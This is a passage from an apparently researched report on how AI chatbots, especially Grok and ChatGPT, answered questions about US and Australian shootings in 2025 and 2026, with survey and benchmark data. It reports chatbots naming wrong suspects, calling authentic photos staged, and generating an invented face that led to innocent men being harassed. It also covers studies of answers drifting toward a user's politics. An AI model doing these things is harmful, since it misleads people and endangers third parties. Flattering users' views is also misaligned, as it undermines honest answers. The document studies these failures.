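Perplexity took the strongest action in response, removing its bot from X. The bot had also called the shooting a "hypothetical scenario" and suggested that a White House statement about Kirk's death was fabricated. A Perplexity spokesperson told CBS News that the bot lacked the company's latest improvements. X did not answer CBS's questions about Grok.

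Chatbot answers also entered the wider argument over which side was to blame. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet, quoted ChatGPT's statement that assassinations with a left-wing motive are "exceptionally rare" in recent US history. It contrasted this with a left-wing movement's record of shootings, stabbings and firebombings, apparently to show that the chatbot was playing down left-wing violence. People on the right can thus cite an answer without treating the chatbot as an authority.

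### Bondi Beach

On 14 December 2025, two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah gathering at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. One of the gunmen also died. Ahmed al Ahmed, a bystander who owned a tobacco shop, wrestled a gun from one of the attackers and became widely known as a hero. Some people online refused to accept that a man with a Muslim name had disarmed a gunman. The dispute was more about religion and Israel than about American parties, so it is only a partial guide to arguments between Democrats and Republicans.

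Grok's answers helped the doubters. When asked about the video of al Ahmed and the gunman, it called the footage "an old viral video of a man climbing a palm tree" and suggested that it might be staged, according to Gizmodo's *Grok Is Glitching and Spewing Misinformation About The Bondi Beach Shooting* (2025). It also misidentified the injured al Ahmed in a photo as an Israeli hostage and named a nonexistent 47-year-old IT professional, Edward Crabtree, as the hero.

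The Sydney Morning Herald's *Fake hero, wrong suspect* (2025) traced Crabtree to a fake news article with quotes from his hospital bed. The article came from a website registered in Iceland on the day of the attack, under a name resembling that of a real Australian news outlet. This failure differed from the one in Idaho because Grok had found a source, but the source was a hoax. A reader who followed the usual advice and asked Grok for a link might have received a link to the fake article.

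Some users shared another Grok answer to support a conspiracy theory that a survivor photographed with blood on his face was a "crisis actor", someone who fakes injuries for the cameras. Grok had labelled the authentic photo "staged" or "fake", according to AFP's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025). AFP does not say how many people saw the answer. AFP published its correction on 17 December, three days after the attack.

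Grok was also malfunctioning on unrelated questions that Sunday. It answered a question about the technology company Oracle with a summary of the Bondi shooting, and gave advice about acetaminophen to someone who had asked about an abortion drug. It also seemed to confuse the Bondi attack with a shooting at Brown University a few hours earlier. Some of the Bondi errors may therefore have come more from a software fault than from the difficulty of covering breaking news. People who shared the "staged" answer had no way of knowing that Grok was giving other users nonsensical replies.

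### Renee Good and Alex Pretti

On 7 January 2026, an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Nicole Good in her car in Minneapolis. President Trump wrote that she "ran over" the agent, and his administration called her actions domestic terrorism. Closer video showed that she had not run him over but left it unclear whether the car had touched him. People who watched the same footage disagreed about whether he fired in self-defence.

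An X user shared screenshots in which ChatGPT wrote that ICE agents in the shooting had "escalated a chaotic stop, gave conflicting commands" and fired as Good tried to leave, and placed responsibility on the agent "who pulled the trigger". The Daily Beast's *MAGA Goon Rages at 'Woke' ChatGPT Take on Mom's Slaying* (2026) reports that Katie Miller, a conservative commentator and former Trump aide, replied that ChatGPT was "dangerously woke" and had described the events wrongly. She recommended xAI as "the only truth-seeking AI". In 2025 she was reportedly leaving the government to work full time for Musk, xAI's founder.

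This is the best-documented case of a screenshot from a private chatbot in these disputes, but the answer is hard to class as simply accurate or wrong. Anyone can check on video whether agents gave conflicting commands. Whether they "escalated" the stop is partly a judgement, and responsibility for the death was what people were arguing about. ChatGPT stated all three with the same confidence. An answer limited to the commands would have been easier to defend but much less useful to someone who wanted a verdict.

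The Daily Beast gives no view count for the screenshots and does not report whether the person who shared them agreed with ChatGPT or was complaining about it. Miller's reply fits a pattern from the Hortman case, in which a prominent figure on the right brought a chatbot's answer to many more people by attacking it. Musk promised a better Grok and Miller recommended a different company, but neither argued that chatbots should not judge political violence.

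Federal officers killed a second Minneapolis resident, the nurse Alex Pretti, on 24 January. The Department of Homeland Security said officers fired in self-defence after he approached them with a handgun. Video showed him holding a phone before agents tackled him, and authenticated footage showed an agent taking a gun from his holster. Indicator lists Pretti's killing among the events about which Grok "confidently spread misinformation", but does not quote any of its answers. The detailed reports about his death concern images.

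### Fabricated images

AI images belong in a separate category from text answers because people use them differently. Someone who posts a chatbot's verdict wants readers to know that a chatbot wrote it, because that is supposed to give it authority. An AI image usually works only if viewers take it for a photograph. Trust in neutral machines can't explain why people believed an image they didn't know was AI-generated.

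After Good's death, X users asked Grok to remove the agent's mask from a frame of bystander video, and Grok generated a made-up face. The head of an anti-Trump political committee posted the image with the words "We need his name," and the post drew more than 1.3 million views, according to AFP's *After Minneapolis shooting, AI fabrications of victim and shooter* (2026). He later claimed he had deleted the post after learning that the image was AI-made, but AFP found that users could still see it. Four AI-made falsehoods about the shooting together drew 4.24 million views on four platforms.

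A name soon circulated with the invented face. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* describes how it belonged to at least two men with no connection to the shooting, both of whom became targets of public anger. One of them, a shop owner in Missouri, told PolitiFact that he had never been to Minnesota. Tuquero (2026) reports in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* that Meta removed his personal Facebook account and rejected his appeal. News organisations identified the agent by conventional means, partly from court records about an earlier incident.

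People on both sides used an altered picture of Pretti. Someone appears to have asked an AI tool to sharpen a blurry video frame, and the resulting image showed one officer without a head and made the object in Pretti's hand look like a gun. Some users offered it as proof that he had been armed. Dick Durbin, a Democratic senator from Illinois, displayed it on the Senate floor while condemning the killing. Durbin's office admitted the mistake a day after he shared his speech, but called the image "slightly edited", according to *'Misrepresent reality'* (Goldhamer and Chopra, 2026).

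In *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*, Briceño (2026) reports that PolitiFact uploaded the picture to Gemini, which detected SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google adds to images its tools create or edit. Gemini's answer was accurate, and the watermark was stronger evidence than the model's opinion of whether the picture looked real. However, an image from another company's tool may carry no such mark, so Gemini's failure to find one would not make an image authentic.

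People often describe these images as "enhanced", which suggests that the detail was in the original. A Facebook page used that word for a video in which Pretti's gun appeared to go off in an agent's hand. Duke (2026), in *Video Of Alex Pretti's Gun Misfiring In ICE Agent's Hand*, found that AI had added the muzzle flash, smoke and sparks. Duke took no position on whether the gun had misfired, since showing that the video was fake could not settle that.

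A Utah sheriff's office was also fooled during the search for Kirk's killer. It reposted an AI-altered version of an FBI photo and later warned that the alteration had distorted the man's clothing and face. An image like that could have led people to send police tips about the wrong person.

### Later incidents in 2026

Later disputes also involved AI images, but published accounts contain few further cases of someone citing a chatbot's text answer. In April 2026 a gunman stormed the Washington hotel where Trump was attending the White House correspondents' dinner, and prosecutors charged Cole Tomas Allen with attempting to assassinate him. Eurovision News Spotlight's *5 viral myths as dinner shooting sparks fresh conspiracy theories* covers an AI-generated video of the suspect running past guards, which its creator had presented as improved security footage. None of the five myths came from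 a chatbot's written answer.

After two teenagers attacked a San Diego mosque in May 2026 and then killed themselves, an X account with more than 685,000 followers claimed that classmates had identified them as a transgender couple. The post drew more than 4 million views. When a user asked Grok for the source, the account itself replied, "I'm the source." *No evidence that San Diego mosque shooting suspects were transgender couple* (Cercone, 2026) found no public evidence for the claim and does not report whether or how Grok answered. The question was useful even without Grok's answer, because it prompted the poster to reveal how little evidence supported the claim.

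Asking Grok whether a story is true can also spread it. Lead Stories' *Fake New York Post Headlines From Parody Rabbi Account* (September 2026) described an account that posts invented newspaper headlines and asks Grok whether they are real. The stories are not about actual crimes, but they show that the person asking "is this true?" may have made up the claim, and that everyone who scrolls past sees the headline even if Grok rejects it.

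### Corrections after the fact

Some users got a correction by arguing with the chatbot. When Grok described video from the Bondi attack as footage of a cyclone, a user told it to look again and it corrected the error. But the user who challenged Grok about Robinson's politics pushed it towards a false statement about his party registration. Grok changed its answer after an objection in both threads, so readers could not take the change as evidence that the new answer was right.

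A retraction also reaches only some of the people who saw the mistake. After naming the wrong man following Kirk's death, Grok posted a correction, but this would not have changed any screenshots of its earlier posts, and people who had seen the original claim had no particular reason to come across the correction. Indicator noted in March 2026 that even X's head of product was publicly correcting Grok's mistakes, but an executive can do that for only a handful of posts.

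Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it had published fact-checks of them. Its examples included AI-generated images and wars, and did not focus particularly on American crimes. Still, a person who returns to a chatbot days after an attack can't assume that its answers will reflect the correction, even though a search tool could find the evidence by then.

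None of the reports measures whether people who saw a false answer later saw the correction, or whether it mattered to them. The view counts cover only the false claims, and they don't show how many viewers believed them. Some of the 1.8 million views of the Idaho claims may have come from people who were sceptical or had already heard the sheriff.

### The selection problem

These cases cannot show how often chatbots get such disputes wrong, because fact-checkers and reporters look for failures. When Grok correctly answers a question about a suspect's party, reporters usually don't write about it. Indicator estimates that tens of thousands of X users ask Grok to check something every day, while the reports above quote a few dozen answers from seven months.

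CBS News found 10 Grok posts that named the wrong suspect in Kirk's killing and a dozen that described Kirk as alive, but Grok's error rate can't be estimated from those counts. Suppose Grok answered 20,000 questions about the shooting over those days. If reporters found every error, the error rate would be about 0.1%. If they found only one error in a hundred, it would be 11%. CBS did not set out to estimate a rate.

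Accurate answers get into the news mainly when a powerful person objects to them. Grok's refusal to blame "the left" after Hortman's death made the news because Musk owned the chatbot. The correct replies about Robinson's registration were recorded only because they contradicted a false one. Case reports like these don't include ordinary users who settle an argument with a correct answer, though this may be the most common outcome.

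The Daily Beast and Gizmodo, both openly hostile to Musk and his allies, supplied the main accounts of the cases in which a chatbot's answer embarrassed the right. The Blaze and the Washington Free Beacon covered errors and answers that bothered conservatives. The facts they report can be accurate, but counting the cases would partly measure what each newsroom wanted to cover. The list is therefore not evidence that one party cites chatbots more than the other, or that Grok makes more mistakes than ChatGPT. Grok's mistakes are also easier for reporters to find because its replies are public.

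Results from systematic tests are less alarming. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with search engines on false narratives and found that the chatbots failed less often. A chatbot failed if it repeated the falsehood or did not challenge it, while a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. These standards differ, and foreign propaganda that monitors have already identified is easier to refute than a rumour about an unnamed gunman. Still, people who don't ask a chatbot will consult another source, which may be worse. Indicator notes research suggesting that Grok may be right more often than wrong across many questions, but still warns against relying on any single answer about fast-moving news.

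## Tests of whether chatbots give accurate and consistent answers

Nobody has a list of correct answers to the questions people ask chatbots under posts about a shooting, so researchers estimate how often a chatbot is right by comparing its verdicts with another rater's, usually a professional fact-checker's. The agreement rate is the share of items on which two raters, human or machine, give the same verdict.

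A chatbot that agrees with fact-checkers on 58% of posts isn't necessarily wrong about the other 42%, because fact-checkers also disagree with one another, sometimes about the evidence and sometimes about whether a half-true post counts as false. If two fact-checkers agree on only 60% of posts, the chatbot is doing about as well as another fact-checker would.

In the newest version of a study by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts as true, false or uncertain. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, Wack and Warren report, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

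The February 2026 version of *@Grok Is This True?* had less favourable results, from a sample of 100 posts. Grok agreed with fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, both significantly below the 64.0% agreement among the fact-checkers themselves. The gap between Grok and the fact-checkers shrank from 9.5 percentage points in that version to 1.4 in the later one. Agreement among the fact-checkers fell by 4.7 points, while Grok's rate rose by only 3.4. Each rate could still be several points too high or too low, because 188 posts is a small sample.

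No chatbot could reach 100% on this test, because the fact-checkers sometimes disagreed with each other. If all three rated every post, and they were unanimous on 39% of posts and split two to one on the rest, any two of them would agree 59.3% of the time (0.39 + 0.61 × 1/3). A chatbot that always sided with the majority would agree with a fact-checker about 80% of the time (0.39 + 0.61 × 2/3). That would be the highest possible score, and it would be lower if the fact-checkers sometimes split three ways. So Grok agreed with the fact-checkers about as often as they agreed with each other, but noticeably less often than a majority vote of the three would have.

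Similar agreement rates can also hide disagreements that differ in severity. If one fact-checker rates a post "false" and another rates it "uncertain", they disagree only mildly. Grok could disagree with fact-checkers just as often by rating posts "true" that they all consider false, which would do far more damage in an argument about who shot someone.

People don't always agree on what Grok's verdict was. Wack and Warren had two people sort 100 Grok replies by verdict (true, false, mixed or declined), and the two agreed on 84. When both thought Grok had given a clear true or false verdict, they agreed on which it was 99% of the time. Most disagreements were over replies that one person read as a clear verdict and the other as a hedge. People on opposite sides of an argument could both quote such a reply.

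### Contradictions between chatbots

*@Grok Is This True?* found that Grok and Perplexity gave the same verdict on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one bot called the claim true and the other called it false, so each side of an argument could cite a bot. On the remaining third, the disagreement was milder, presumably because one bot hedged.

Wack and Warren seem to have found much better agreement. They drew 600 records from their early 2026 data, 200 each for Grok's verdicts of "true", "false" and "mixed", and had a Perplexity model rate the same posts without access to Grok's answers. Where Perplexity reached a clear verdict, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones.

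Most of the difference comes from how the two teams treated hedged answers. Wack and Warren's percentages include only posts on which both models gave a clear verdict, and the models contradicted each other on 64 of those 355 posts, or 18%. Leaving out the milder disagreements in the Renault data gives a similar 21% (13.6 out of 52.6 + 13.6), though the true figure is higher if some of the agreement consisted of two hedges. So when both models give a clear verdict, they contradict each other roughly a fifth of the time in either study.

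Grok's hedged answers give people another reason to ask a different chatbot. Perplexity gave a clear verdict on 167 of the claims that Grok had called mixed, and it rated 100 of them accurate. Someone who wanted a plain "true" but got a "partly" from Grok could often have gotten a "true" from Perplexity.

Two chatbots may agree and both be wrong. Wack and Warren warn that the rates they report overstate accuracy wherever the models err in the same direction, which can happen if both find the same false report. After Kirk's death, a second chatbot that repeated the wrong suspect's name would have added no evidence.

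How often chatbots disagree also depends on the claim. PsyPost covered a comparison in which Grok's verdicts on contested statements closely resembled those of other models. Grok affirmed that people are causing climate change and rejected the claim that Trump is truthful, which surprised one of the researchers, given Musk's messaging. But there are years of published evidence on both claims. Lenz Research compared leading models on claims submitted by users and found that the models agreed far more often when all of them were confident. When at least one was not, the answer a user got could "hinge on the model they happen to ask". This probably applies to rumours about an unidentified gunman.

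### One chatbot and many answers

Grok can also contradict itself. The best measurement comes from the Digital Forensic Research Lab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, which covers the first days of the war in June 2025. The researchers collected about 450,000 posts that Grok had published in three languages from 12 to 15 June. Another AI model classified nearly 130,000 of these as related to the conflict, and almost half of those were about misinformation and verification.

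An AI-generated video that supposedly showed Tel Aviv's airport in ruins drew more than 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under it 353 times and received 312 replies. Before a Community Note appeared on the post, 31% of Grok's replies said the video showed damage at the airport, while others called it fake or placed it in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute.

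Because the replies vary, a user can easily get a screenshot that supports their side. If each reply has a 31% chance of confirming the video, and the replies are independent, a user who asks three times has a 67% chance of getting at least one confirmation (1 − 0.69³), and one who asks five times has an 84% chance. In a busy thread, other people's questions have already produced both answers, so the user doesn't have to ask.

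Grok's accuracy improved once the Community Note appeared. It began citing the note within about a minute and used it 67 times to reject the video, although some replies still called the footage real. Grok was consistent on a different claim, that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel, responding more than 170 times that it could not verify this. The researchers suggest that accurate news of strikes on Israel may have led Grok to misjudge fake videos of the damage by making the footage seem plausible.

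The airport video was probably an extreme case. Wack and Warren recorded 23,572 true-or-false verdicts from Grok on 19,042 posts in early 2026, so at most 4,530 posts received more than one verdict. Grok's verdicts conflicted on 233 posts, at least 5% of those with repeated verdicts. The researchers collected only a tenth of the matching questions and would probably have found conflicts on more posts if they had collected them all.

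### Tests on recent news

Tests from 2026 show that chatbots have become good at finding facts that a news organisation has already published. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the February test on same-day news. The test used five-option multiple-choice questions based on BBC articles from six regional services, and every chatbot could search the web. Google's Gemini 3 Flash came first with 95.6% correct, followed by Grok 4 with 95.0%. Gemini 3 Pro, also from Google, scored 93.7%, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5 85.0%, and OpenAI's older, smaller GPT-4o mini 69.0%.

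Grok 4 finished ten points ahead of GPT-5, which might surprise someone who had read only news stories about Grok's mistakes. But the researchers tested Grok 4 with its own search tool, not the X account that replies when users tag it, and the two can behave differently. In the earlier sample of 100 posts, versions of Grok accessed through xAI's programming interface agreed with fact-checkers more often than the X account did.

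The multiple-choice format evidently helped all the models a lot. With web search switched off, they still got between 51% and 61% of questions right, although the events had happened after their training and random guessing among the five options would have scored 20%. For one day's questions in April, the researchers removed the options, which people who tag a chatbot under a post don't provide either. The best systems' scores fell by 11% to 13%, and the average fall was 16% to 17%.

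Scores fell much further when the researchers slightly altered a fact in the question. Models that had answered 88% to 96% of normal questions correctly answered only 19% to 70% of the altered ones correctly. The most vulnerable model answered as if the altered fact were true 64% of the time.

The model that detected the most false premises caught 80% of them but ranked second in accuracy. The most accurate model caught 59%, and ranked first because it was good at finding the right source. A chatbot can therefore detect a false premise without finding the correct fact, or find the fact without pointing out the false premise. In an argument about a shooting, failing to point out the false premise may matter more. If a user asks when "the Democratic gunman" bought his rifle, an answer that gives only the correct date will seem to confirm that he was a Democrat.

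Over 70% of all errors were retrieval errors, in which the chatbot found the wrong source or no relevant one. When it had the right article, it almost always extracted the right answer. Suzgun and colleagues also found that the chatbots used noticeably different sets of sources for the same events, which may help explain why their answers contradict each other.

These results come from favourable conditions, because the BBC is easy to find through web search and every question had an answer in a published article. In the first hours after an attack, the right answer to "who did it?" may be that nobody knows. The test provides little evidence of how often chatbots would say so.

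Chatbots do worse on questions about known hoaxes. In January, NewsGuard tested 11 leading chatbots on 10 false claims circulating about topics in the news for its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. This doesn't contradict the BBC test, because NewsGuard chose only claims it knew to be false. People who tag Grok under a viral post often ask about such claims, but about half of the posts people question seem to be true, so 28% is not an estimate of how often chatbots mislead users in general.

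Chatbots can make mistakes even when questions are worded carefully. Full Fact's reporters wrote neutral questions of the kind a reader might ask, and some models still identified AI-generated political banners and a forged council poster as genuine.

Chatbots judge claims much more accurately when they can find a published fact-check of them. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked over 18 years. Each model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, gives the scores as macro F1, which weights every rating equally, however rare, and has a maximum of 1. Models relying only on their training scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Extra reasoning added 0.06 on average, and web search helped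 some models more than others.

The best system scored 0.90 when the researchers gave it relevant summaries of PolitiFact's articles, compared with 0.27 without them. But the summaries described the same fact-checks whose ratings the model had to predict, so the result shows that models can use a fact-check when they have one. It doesn't show how they would judge a claim that nobody has checked. The low scores also look worse than they would on a simpler test, because a model got no credit for choosing "Mostly False" when a claim was rated "False".

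Nearly 99% of the outlets the search-enabled models cited were rated generally credible. But the mix leaned left, even after the researchers excluded PolitiFact. They could not tell whether the lean came from the models, their search tools or the outlets available. A conservative who distrusts these sources may reject a correct answer.

Grok's public replies offer some evidence that chatbots use published fact-checks outside the laboratory. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during the 2026 war involving Iran, Grok gave some accurate answers that cited Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking organisation. The analysis covers a year of Grok replies that mentioned Factnameh, so it leaves out many cases in which Grok failed to find a relevant fact-check and can't be used to estimate an error rate for the war.

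### Answers that drift towards the user's politics

Tests that put each question in a new conversation miss inconsistency caused by what the chatbot has learned about the user. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) examined this in *AI Pandering* using simulated users. A Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played five political characters, ranging from a progressive activist to a right-wing populist, each in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone. It argued with GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, and with Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines. The characters expressed opinions without naming their ideology, and the researchers repeated each combination of character and tone 100 times.

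*AI Pandering* reports in its abstract that the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. This result is hard to interpret because DeepSeek was instructed to win the argument and also decided when the chatbot had agreed. A neutral chatbot might also accept some of the opinions at once. For example, the mainstream conservative argued that both parties should be able to trust elections, and the mainstream liberal argued that US elections are overwhelmingly secure.

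A better test was to ask the same factual questions, in the same words, after every conversation. One question was whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT gave an explicit no in over 85% of its answers to centrist and liberal characters, but in only about 60% to 70% of its answers to the populist right-wing character. Grok's rate fell less, from about 75% for liberal characters to 65% for the populist right-wing one.

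Most of the other answers did not endorse the false claim. The chatbots typically mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before saying that investigations had found no evidence. But if a user cropped a screenshot after the first sentence, the answer would appear to support the claim. Viewers would also see the same neutral question regardless of the conversation before it.

ChatGPT and Grok hardly changed their written answers about the causes of global warming or the harm done by vaccines. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that answers change more when a question leaves room for hedging. They didn't ask about political violence, but a question about which party's rhetoric inspired a gunman leaves plenty of room for hedging.

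The drift is probably smaller with real people. The simulated users expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do, so the researchers describe their estimates as an upper limit. A tag on X also gives Grok much less information about the user than a long private argument does, which may be why researchers who read Grok's public replies saw little sycophancy.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) gives a common explanation for such drift. During training, people rank a model's answers and tend to prefer agreeable ones, so the model learns to agree even if no company intends it.

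A chatbot can change its answer in response to a user's stated opinion or to a label such as "I'm a Republican". With a label, it has to infer what Republicans think, so *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) treats that shift as a kind of stereotyping. It varies the two cues separately because when a user gives both, the answer doesn't show which one changed it. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) adds loaded words and slanted premises, which can reveal a user's politics even in a single tagged question.

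Brazilian researchers also tested 21 models, including versions of GPT, Grok and Gemini, with a left-wing user, a right-wing user and one whose politics were not disclosed. Every model changed its answers to some extent to fit the user, Agência FAPESP reported.

### Has the left or the right been more violent since 2016?

Arguments about a particular attack often turn to each side's record of violence. In June 2025 an X user asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, and Musk publicly disagreed with its answer. The Independent's *Elon Musk calls Grok answer a 'major fail'* quotes the reply: "Since 2016, data suggests right-wing political violence has been more frequent and deadly." Grok gave the 2021 Capitol riot and a 2019 mass shooting in El Paso as examples. It described left-wing violence as rising but less lethal and often aimed at property, and cautioned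 that attribution "remains contentious due to varying definitions of violence".

Musk replied that this was "objectively false" and that Grok was "parroting legacy media". He gave no figures of his own in that reply.

The New York Times later put the question to several versions of Grok in a test of 41 political questions. Its reporters used xAI's programming interface and added the system prompts the company had used on different dates. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the version from 16 May said it couldn't answer "without neutral statistics". The version from 6 July, whose instructions called for "politically incorrect" answers, said "the left has been associated with more violent incidents".

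Within two months, Grok avoided the question, then blamed the right more in a public reply in June, then blamed the left more. The record of attacks over the decade had not changed enough in that time to explain the reversal. The Times recreated the May and July versions, so Grok's actual answers on X might have been different, but the test is still good evidence that the instructions affected the answer. A version without xAI's political instructions gave more neutral answers across the 41 questions, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

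The data favour Grok's June answer. One widely debated count comes from *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States*, published in September 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It covers 750 attacks and plots from January 1994 to 4 July 2025, and includes only premeditated violence, or threats of it, by people outside government who pursued political goals by trying to create a broad psychological impact.

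Axios' *Study* (2025) reports 152 right-wing attacks and 41 left-wing ones since 2016. Over the past decade, right-wing attackers killed 112 people and left-wing attackers killed 13. By this count, right-wing attackers carried out nearly four times as many attacks and killed almost nine times as many people, so Musk was wrong to call Grok's answer false.

In the first half of 2025 there were five left-wing attacks or plots and one right-wing, which CSIS described as the first time in 30 years that left-wing incidents had outnumbered far-right ones. Just Security's *Correctly Assessing Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* argues that the CSIS report "risks feeding false narratives" and that the far right remains a much greater threat. Left-wing incidents had previously peaked at eight a year, in 2020 and 2022, so five in six months was a high rate but not a huge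 increase. The steep fall in right-wing attacks contributed more to the reversal. With totals this small, a handful of further attacks, or different judgments about the motives for a few, could have changed the result.

Those decisions matter because the count depends on what researchers classify as terrorism. Daniel Byman, who co-wrote the report, explained in OPB's *A report claims left-wing terrorism is rising* (2025) that they focused on risk to life. They left out arson attacks on Tesla property because nobody seemed to have intended to kill anyone, and would not count a swastika painted on a synagogue for a similar reason. Including property crimes would add incidents on both sides, and researchers would have to collect them to know the new ratio.

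Such a count might conceivably support the July version's statement about "violent incidents", since much of the damage during the 2020 protests was to property. But The Decoder's quotation does not cite a dataset, and according to the CSIS figures the statement is wrong by a wide margin.

*Politically Motivated Killers*, published in February 2026 by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, covers murders from 1975 to 2025. It attributes 363 to right-wing attackers and 68 to left-wing ones. Islamist attackers killed 3,118 people, mostly on 11 September 2001.

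| Source | Period | What it counts | Right-wing | Left-wing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 2016 to 4 July 2025 | Attacks | 152 | 41 |
| CSIS | Past decade | Deaths | 112 | 13 |
| CSIS | First half of 2025 | Attacks and plots | 1 | 5 |
| Cato Institute | 1975 to 2025 | Murders | 363 | 68 |

The Washington Examiner's *Liberals rely on skewed studies to claim right-wing violence is more common* objected to an earlier version of the Cato figures, published in September 2025. Cato had excluded the September 11 attacks as an outlier but kept the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people. Excluding September 11 doesn't affect the comparison between left and right, because Cato counts Islamist attacks separately, but including Oklahoma City does. Without the bombing, the right-wing total in the newer report falls from 363 to 195, or from more than five times the left-wing total to almost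 three times. The objection doesn't affect the question Grok received, because the bombing took place two decades before 2016.

The Cato Institute also had to decide which beliefs belong to which side. It counts white supremacists, opponents of abortion and incels (men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships) as right-wing, and black nationalists, animal rights activists and people motivated by hostility to the police as left-wing. Someone could reasonably argue that an incel has no place on the political spectrum, or that a black nationalist has little in common with the Democratic Party. People in partisan arguments often use these figures as counts of violence by Democrats and Republicans, but none of the figures measures that.

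Other institutions also attribute most of the deaths to the right. An analysis published by PBS attributes about 75% to 80% of domestic terrorism deaths since 2001 to the right. *Western Far-Right Terrorism in 2025 and Beyond*, a review from the Singapore research school RSIS, cites the Anti-Defamation League's count, in which the right committed 76% of extremist killings from 2015 to 2024, including all 13 in 2024.

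Even percentages like these depend on which other deaths are included in the total. CSIS attributes 82 deaths over the past decade to jihadists. The 112 deaths caused by the right make up 90% of those caused by the left and right together, but 54% once the jihadist deaths are included. A chatbot could give either figure accurately, but readers who saw only the number would get very different impressions depending on which one it gave.

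All the totals are small for a country of more than 300 million people, which makes it risky to judge either side by a single year. Alex Nowrasteh, who compiled the Cato data, argued against a government crackdown after Kirk's death, telling TIME that one horrible murder is not evidence of a trend across society.

A short answer can still be accurate if it names the period and the measure. CSIS counts more right-wing than left-wing attacks and deaths since 2016, but more left-wing than right-wing attacks and plots in the first half of 2025. Grok's June answer stated the main comparison correctly but did not mention the reversal, which CSIS had not yet published. A chatbot can now correctly name the right when one user asks about the years since 2016 and the left when another asks about early 2025, but screenshots of the two answers would appear to contradict each other if they omitted the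 dates.

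## Whether partisans see chatbots as neutral

Someone who cites a chatbot against a political opponent needs the opponent, or at least the onlookers, to accept it as neutral. Research on this has measured three things that are easy to confuse. Trust in AI is a general attitude reported in polls. Perceived slant is the political lean readers say they see in an answer. Measured slant is the lean researchers find when they score answers themselves. The results don't always match. Republicans tend to view AI more favourably than Democrats do, but also see more left-wing slant in chatbots' answers.

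### Trust in AI by party

Few people in either party say they usually trust chatbots on politics. Shin (2026), in *Where Americans get and trust political information*, reports an October 2025 survey of 2,954 Americans by Washington University in St. Louis. Only 12% trusted political information from chatbots "most of the time" or "just about always", and more than half almost never did. Trust was about equally low among Democrats, Republicans and independents. By contrast, more than half of Democrats but only about a quarter of Republicans trusted traditional media. A Republican who rejects a newspaper report about a shooter may not object to ChatGPT on partisan grounds, but probably doesn't trust it much either.

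Trust looks higher in a June poll reported in The Center Square's *Most Americans don't trust AI for news* (2026). The poll asked 2,585 people whether they trusted AI to provide accurate and unbiased information on politics and current events. Still, 57% of voters trusted it "not very much" or "not at all". The article describes 39% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats as trusting AI "a great deal", but those figures probably include people who trusted it only somewhat, since otherwise almost nobody would fall between great trust and distrust. The sampling error on the gap between the parties is at least four points, so the five-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

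Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) asked 1,000 adults in March how comfortable they would be using a chatbot to help choose a candidate. Answers differed slightly by party, but the difference could easily be chance, since the margin of error was 3.4 points for the whole sample and larger for each party. Of those polled, 24% also said they used chatbots to fact-check something they had seen or heard, and 8% to gather information to win an argument.

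The parties differ more in their opinion of AI as a technology, as Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* found in December 2025.

| Poll | What it measured | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin, October 2025 | Trust chatbots for political information at least most of the time | About 10% | About 10% |
| The Center Square, June 2026 | Trust AI to be accurate and unbiased on politics and current events | 39% | 34% |
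| Verasight, March 2026 | Not comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate | 59% | 63% |
| Navigator Research, December 2025 | Favourable minus unfavourable views of AI | +17 | +2 |

Opinions of the companies have also started to divide by party. Axios (2026) reported that in the Axios Harris Poll 100, which scores the reputations of well-known brands, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap for Anthropic was 1 point. If this continues, which chatbot someone cites may begin to matter in an argument, although people can like a company and still think its chatbot is biased.

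AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) asked 1,036 adults in July and August how likely they were to consider information factual if it had each of 12 characteristics. Verification by "an AI bot or agent" ranked last, with only 9% very likely to consider information factual on that basis and 66% not likely to. By comparison, 37% were not likely to do so on the basis of "someone you agree with politically."

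People who use chatbots for politics are more trusting of them. In a May 2026 poll by the Rainey Center, a policy organisation, 59% of voters who used AI for political information trusted what it told them, according to Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*. But these users made up only 9% of voters, so someone who posts a Grok verdict may overestimate how much it impresses readers. About half of all voters in the poll thought AI tools were biased, and 40% of those, or roughly a fifth of all voters, thought the bias was liberal.

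### How people rate answers without knowing the chatbot

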